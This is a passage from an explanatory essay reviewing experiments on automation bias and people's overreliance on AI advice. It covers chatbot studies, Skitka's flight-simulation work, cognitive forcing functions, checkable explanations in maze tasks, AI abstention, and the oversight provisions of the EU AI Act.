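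Their prediction about a human adviser is reasonable but untested, since Shaw and Nave's experiments did not include one. Logg's experiments suggest that it might be only partly right, because people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 study by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, which found that interacting with a biased AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. A chatbot's conversational manner may matter too, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender.

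Other researchers have begun to use cognitive surrender to explain their own results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on math problems and how much they retained. The paper argues that calculators did not have this effect because they left the reasoning to the student, and it takes the loss as a sign of cognitive surrender on a large scale. But students who practice less can be expected to learn less, whatever their reason, so the loss would look the same if they only wanted to finish their homework with as little effort as possible.

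As of December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a direct replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) ran the closest test in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*. They showed 103 people 30 problems with answers labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or a computer, and asked whether each answer was correct. People accepted the tempting wrong answers 54.2% of the time under the ChatGPT label and 50.3% under the computer label, a difference that could be due to chance. The ChatGPT label clearly increased acceptance only for easy sums such as 3 + 4, where the answers were right.

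Participants accepted correct answers to the harder puzzles no more often than wrong ones (51.1% under the ChatGPT label and 47.4% under the other label). This suggests that many people who accept a chatbot's wrong answer to such a puzzle could not have recognized the right one, at least without more help or a stronger reason to try. If so, their mistakes are weak evidence that they were trying to save effort.

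The experiment compared one machine with another, so it can't show how much people defer to machines in general. In a pretest, 35 other people judged the same answers with no source named, and accepted only 35% to 38% of the wrong ones. People may therefore find a wrong answer more convincing when it is attributed to any machine. But the pretest was small, and Fabio and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the pretest and the main experiment.

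### When people could say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The main outcome was whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Each participant saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and the model Step 3.5 Flash answered the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always say that they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

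In the first experiment, people did so for 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, which used stored wrong answers so that the AI never failed to respond, the share fell from 44% to 3%. In the third, average confidence rose from about 30 out of 100 without the AI to 76 with it.

Across the three experiments that recorded correct answers, people with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must have led some of them to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. This drop shows the AI's influence more clearly than Shaw and Nave's follow rate, which included many people who would have made the same mistake anyway.

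The simplest version of the miser hypothesis, that people want to do as little as possible, can't by itself explain this behavior. Participants could admit ignorance by leaving the box empty, which took the least effort. Consulting the AI meant requesting an answer, reading it and typing a reply, yet in the third experiment people with nothing at stake did this for an average of 5.4 of the six questions. They may have felt that they owed the researchers an answer because they were being paid to take part. The AI would then have been the easiest way to provide one.

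### What money changed

In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by saying "I don't know". In the fourth and fifth experiments, they saw a reminder of these stakes before every question. The fifth also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of only on request.

| Experiment | Stakes | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
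|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The stakes made people with access to the AI more accurate in all three experiments. People also requested its answers less often when they had the choice, for an average of 4.5 of the six questions in the fourth experiment instead of 5.3. But the stakes did not close the gap in "I don't know" answers between people with and without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on how often people admitted ignorance, and it did not do so reliably. The stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by up to nine percentage points without the AI and up to six with it.

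Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability to use it. The improvement in accuracy supports this, since money can't give people knowledge they lack, such as the color of a turtle. They also argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the results, because the AI was nearly always wrong. This argument is weaker, because the participants did not know how unreliable the AI was.

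Under the payment rule, someone who thinks an answer has a probability p of being right expects to earn

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

by giving it. Answering is therefore better than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above 50%. In the third experiment, people with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. If we read that as a probability of 0.735, they expected to gain about 5 cents per answer, so answering was the right choice given what they believed.

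In the fourth experiment, people with the AI and money at stake were right 16% of the time, said "I don't know" 8% of the time and were wrong the other 76%. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, while people with the same stakes but no AI lost only about half a cent. The main problem seems to be that people with the AI badly overestimated how likely they were to be right. They may still have been willing to weigh the risk.

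Marcoccia and colleagues leave open why people felt so sure. Participants may have trusted the AI, felt safer committing to an answer because one was available, or taken fluent writing as a sign of knowledge. The experiments also can't show what happens with an AI that is usually right. The researchers tried three more advanced models, which often answered all but the hardest question correctly. People who were used to better chatbots may therefore have had good reason to expect a correct answer.

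### A saving that is smaller than it looks

People might also use a chatbot to save effort but misjudge how much it saves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested this in three studies with 2,691 people. The tasks were short, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake, or naming an Olympic medalist. In one study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do such tasks alone or with a chatbot. They also asked 600 people, about half of them from the group of 1,001, to predict how much time and mental effort the tasks would take.

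| Average saving from the chatbot | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Mental effort, on a seven-point scale | 0.90 points | 0.62 points |

The saving in time was too small to distinguish from zero. On the easier tasks, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than people without it, largely because they had to write a prompt and wait for a reply. But the chatbot reduced mental effort by about two-thirds as much as people had predicted. A cognitive miser who used it to avoid thinking would therefore have been mostly right to expect less effort, even if the task took longer.

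In the other two studies, participants chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who did saved neither time nor effort. In the first of these, they reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone (2.11 versus 1.99 points). People may have turned to the chatbot on tasks they found harder, so the random comparison is the better guide to how much time and effort the chatbot saves.

People who use a chatbot because they expect it to save them effort are acting as cognitive misers, even when it saves them little. The hypothesis is about what people are trying to do, and someone who drives across town for a discount smaller than the cost of the fuel is still trying to save money.

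But some of the results suggest that people were not weighing effort. For five of the tasks, such as naming the color that white and black make when mixed, only about 2% of people said they would want help from an AI. When people did these tasks with a chatbot on the page, between 21% and 54% used it. They are unlikely to have expected it to save them much effort on such easy questions. Seeing the chatbot may have been enough to prompt them to use it, and some participants said they had tried it out of curiosity or to check their own answers.

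Participants' explanations also suggest they were trying to save time more than effort. Both those who used the chatbot and those who worked alone said they did so because it was faster. Someone who wants to finish sooner may not mind thinking, which is why Kool and his colleagues fixed the length of their card-deck sessions.

Using a chatbot may also make people more likely to choose it again. In the third study, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two more easy tasks. People who had already used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, though on average it was. Yu and colleagues see a risk that using AI strengthens the mistaken belief that leads people to use it, but they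 acknowledge that people may simply have carried on with what they had just been doing.

But if people can be wrong about how much effort a chatbot saves, researchers could explain any pointless use of one by saying that the person expected it to save effort. To test this explanation, they would have to ask people how much effort they expect to save and see whether the answers predict who uses the chatbot. Yu and colleagues compared group averages, so they could not link each person's expectations to that person's choices. A stronger test would be to tell some people how little effort the chatbot saves. Cognitive misers should then use it less, while people acting out of habit may keep using it as before.

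## What gets people to check?

Measures meant to get people to check an automated aid can also help explain why they don't. By the rule (1 − r) × d × L > c, people who weigh effort should check more when they have more to lose from a mistake (a larger L), when checking takes less work (a smaller c), or when they come to think the aid is less reliable (a lower r). A reminder changes none of these, so it should do little for people who skip checks to save effort, though it should help people who simply forget to check.

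### Telling people to verify

In the experiment where pairs of students did no better than students flying alone, Skitka tested reminders by varying the crews' training and display. Some crews learned that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others that they had to do so every time. A third group got the same order to verify, and also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every directive.

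| Training | Wrong directives obeyed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, plus teaching about automation bias | 2.59 |

Neither the on-screen prompt nor the order to verify had a reliable effect on either kind of error. Crews ordered to check every directive still obeyed more than half of the wrong ones. This fits the miser hypothesis, because neither measure made checking easier or gave mistakes worse consequences. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, since the prompt appeared just when the crews needed it. But the prompt accompanied right and wrong directives alike, so the crews may soon have stopped noticing it.

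Crews who learned about automation bias obeyed a third fewer wrong directives than crews with ordinary training. They had also received the order to verify, so comparing them with crews who received only the order is a better test of the teaching. Skitka reports that they did better than the order-only crews too, but the spread of scores in her report suggests that chance could easily explain the gap of 0.72 between groups of about 32 crews. The order and the teaching together probably helped, but it is uncertain how much the teaching added.

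The teaching did not reduce the number of unreported events that crews missed, although it covered those errors too. A student can catch a wrong directive with one glance when the message appears, but has to watch the gauges and the map throughout the flight to catch an event that the aid doesn't report. The teaching may have worked only where checking took little effort. There was also less room for improvement, since nearly half of the crews missed none of the unreported events.

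### Having to answer for the result

Making people answer for their performance gives them a stronger personal reason to avoid mistakes. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability did not make the gauges easier to read, so the students must have been able to check more than they otherwise did. This supports the idea that people hold back effort rather than simply lacking the capacity to check. It also fits the responsibility hypothesis, because people who have to explain a mistake are less comfortable leaving the job to the machine.

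Accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots in the 1998 study. But in a later analysis of the same data, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and made fewer errors.

The experimenters' demands may have added little because airline pilots already answer for their decisions at work. A pilot with a strong sense of duty has a reason to check that other pilots lack, even when nobody will ask about it afterwards. But the researchers did not assign this sense of duty at random. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, or pilots who had checked may have been readier to describe themselves as accountable.

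Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them feel responsible. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but giving them ratings of each candidate on several factors, instead of a single overall score, did. Separate ratings give a recruiter more to check against the application than a single score does.

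### Practice with an aid that fails

Operators may also check more if they have seen the aid fail. In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process control system with an automated diagnostic aid. All learned that the aid could make mistakes, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

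In a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on the simulated life-support system for a space capsule and analyzed the results of 23. Again everyone received a warning. For half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how many faults they had detected.

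The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It reported the first nine faults correctly but missed the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% (about eight of ten) failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% (about two of 11) of those who had practiced with unreported faults. The students with practice had also looked at more readings while the aid was reporting no faults, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

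The advantage disappeared after the aid missed one fault. When it missed another, about a fifth of each group overlooked that fault. The warned students seem to have learned from a single unreported fault during the test what the others had learned in training.

The practice did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who caught the mistake had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the aid. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses had not made people look more closely while the aid was reporting no fault.

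The students directed their extra checks at the kind of failure they had seen, so they evidently had not become more careful in general. A person who weighs effort would do this, because a check is worth more where the aid is known to fail. But someone who was not trying to save effort might do the same after losing trust in one of the aid's functions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because both groups had to make the same clicks to check the aid.

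Experience reduced omission errors in this experiment, whereas teaching had not reduced them in Skitka's. But the test took place on the same day as the training, so it can't show whether operators would still watch for unreported faults after the aid had worked perfectly for months. The checking rule implies that they would have less and less reason to.

### Thinking before the advice arrives

A system can make people pause or think before they see an answer, instead of asking them to check it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, and gives examples such as checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

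In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs. Participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forcing versions, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The analysis covered 199 people.

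| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing versions made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but no more accurate overall. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, then on the meals it got right, people must have been right about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time in the forcing versions. So the forcing versions seem to have led people to reject more of the correct suggestions too.

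Trust in the AI explains some of the remaining errors better than saved effort does. Participants who had to answer first had already done the work, so they gained little by then adopting the AI's answer. Yet they did not do significantly better than participants in the other two forcing versions, and people in all three were still much less accurate than people without an AI on the meals it got wrong. Some must have given up a correct answer, or an approach that would have led to one, after seeing the AI's suggestion.

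People also rated the forcing versions as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not more difficult. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that adds a forcing step may catch more errors but lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

The benefits went mostly to people high in need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people above the median on that trait. Among those below it, the share went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. This suggests that a forced pause gives people time to think, but some will just wait for the answer.

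Other figures from the experiment fit the miser hypothesis less well. When the suggestion appeared at once, people high in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people low in it. People low in the trait were hardly ever right either, because they made more mistakes of their own. Someone who enjoys thinking may take in a suggestion more fully and still be misled by it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that people low in need for cognition overrely on AI more often.

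Later evidence on forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially for people low in need for cognition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Various interventions improved this in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

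### Making the check cheaper

In many experiments, explanations have not helped people catch an AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that checking the explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists an estimate for each ingredient, a person who wants to check the total has to judge every ingredient, which takes about as much effort as checking it without the explanation.

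They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI gave the right exit 80% of the time, and people working alone were about as accurate. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the path instead of solving the maze themselves.

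The first study compared mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong exits on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. The highlighted path reduced these errors on the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work, and made no difference on the easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted both results, but they had also expected the path to help on the medium mazes, and it didn't.

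Two further studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") takes more effort to check than a highlighted path, because the reader has to trace it onto the maze. A path that changes color after crossing a wall takes the least effort. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check.

These results support the prediction about effort, but an easier explanation, such as a highlighted path, also helps people who are willing to check a large maze but might get lost in it. The fourth study addresses this by varying only the reward. Among its 114 participants, those who could earn more for a correct answer accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes.

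A larger reward does not make a maze easier or an AI less trustworthy. The studies' standard procedure also gave participants no feedback during the main task, avoiding a problem in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, where feedback came with the reward. The maze result is therefore some of the clearest evidence that people accept wrong answers partly because they do less checking than they could. They may be saving time as well as effort, since most of the studies paid a flat $4 and anyone who finished early earned more per hour.

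The last study used a version of Westbrook's method for putting a price on mental effort. Its 76 participants valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder. People seem to value an explanation partly for the work it saves them, as the cost account predicts.

More recent work on AI systems has had similar results. According to *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when an AI showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation, and less still when it showed the complete solution. In another study it cites, people could better verify an AI's data analysis when the system broke it into smaller goals and assumptions they could edit. A complete solution takes longer to read than a partial one but leaves the reader fewer steps to fill in. Neither result shows that people were trying to save effort, because the extra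 detail could also have helped those who were already trying hard.

### An AI that withholds advice

A system can also reduce the work of checking by giving less advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to an AI that does this. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. They answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. One group got advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions among the first six. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

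| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts were more receptive to an AI that had sometimes withheld advice. Other participants were slightly less receptive, but that difference could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinion, and listen more when they have to do it less often. The mental demand that participants reported after the task fits this explanation.

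Each participant's first answer was already filled in, so leaving it there took the least effort. The experts who ignored the advice may therefore have been cognitive misers too, saving effort just as other people do when they accept a machine's answer without checking it. The experts also became less willing to take advice over the session when the AI always gave it, even though the advice was never wrong.

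Trust could also explain the difference. The researchers had told participants in the withholding group that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, which may have made the advice seem more valuable. The AI that always gave advice sometimes recommended switching from one good option to an equally good one, and experts may have noticed that this advice was of little use.

The experiment gave only sound advice, so it measured acceptance rather than checking and can't show whether people would catch more mistakes. An AI that withheld its least certain answers would make fewer mistakes, but it would also give people less reason to check. Suppose an aid is wrong in 12 of 100 cases and withholds advice in 20, including ten of those 12. Two of its remaining 80 answers are wrong, so its reliability rises from 88% to 97.5%. If a check catches 97% of errors, the expected benefit of checking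 an answer falls from 11.6% to 2.4% of the loss an error would cause. People who weigh that benefit against the effort would check the remaining advice less, and they would have to solve the other 20 cases themselves.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

European law relies partly on making people aware of the problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to enable the people who oversee these systems to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. Under the 2024 text, this would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027.

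Awareness alone is unlikely to achieve much. Skitka's students who had learned about automation bias still obeyed 43% of the wrong directives, and missed as many unreported events as the other students. In Bahner's companion experiment, most of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the aid failed to report. Parasuraman and Manzey go further in the abstract of their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, writing that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That need not contradict Skitka, since training can reduce a tendency without preventing it. Skitka's and Bahner's students weren't professionals overseeing AI, and a law can put pressure on employers that an experimenter can't put on students.

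Besides awareness of bias, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly and override it. If providers meet the interpretation requirement with explanations that are quick to verify, the maze experiments suggest that this could do more good than a warning about bias. Explanations that take as long to check as the original task will give people little more reason to check than before.

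The article also says that, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Skitka's pairs shared a screen, so each student could leave the monitoring to the other. Separate verification makes that harder, unless the second person knows that the first has already approved the match and skips the check for that reason.
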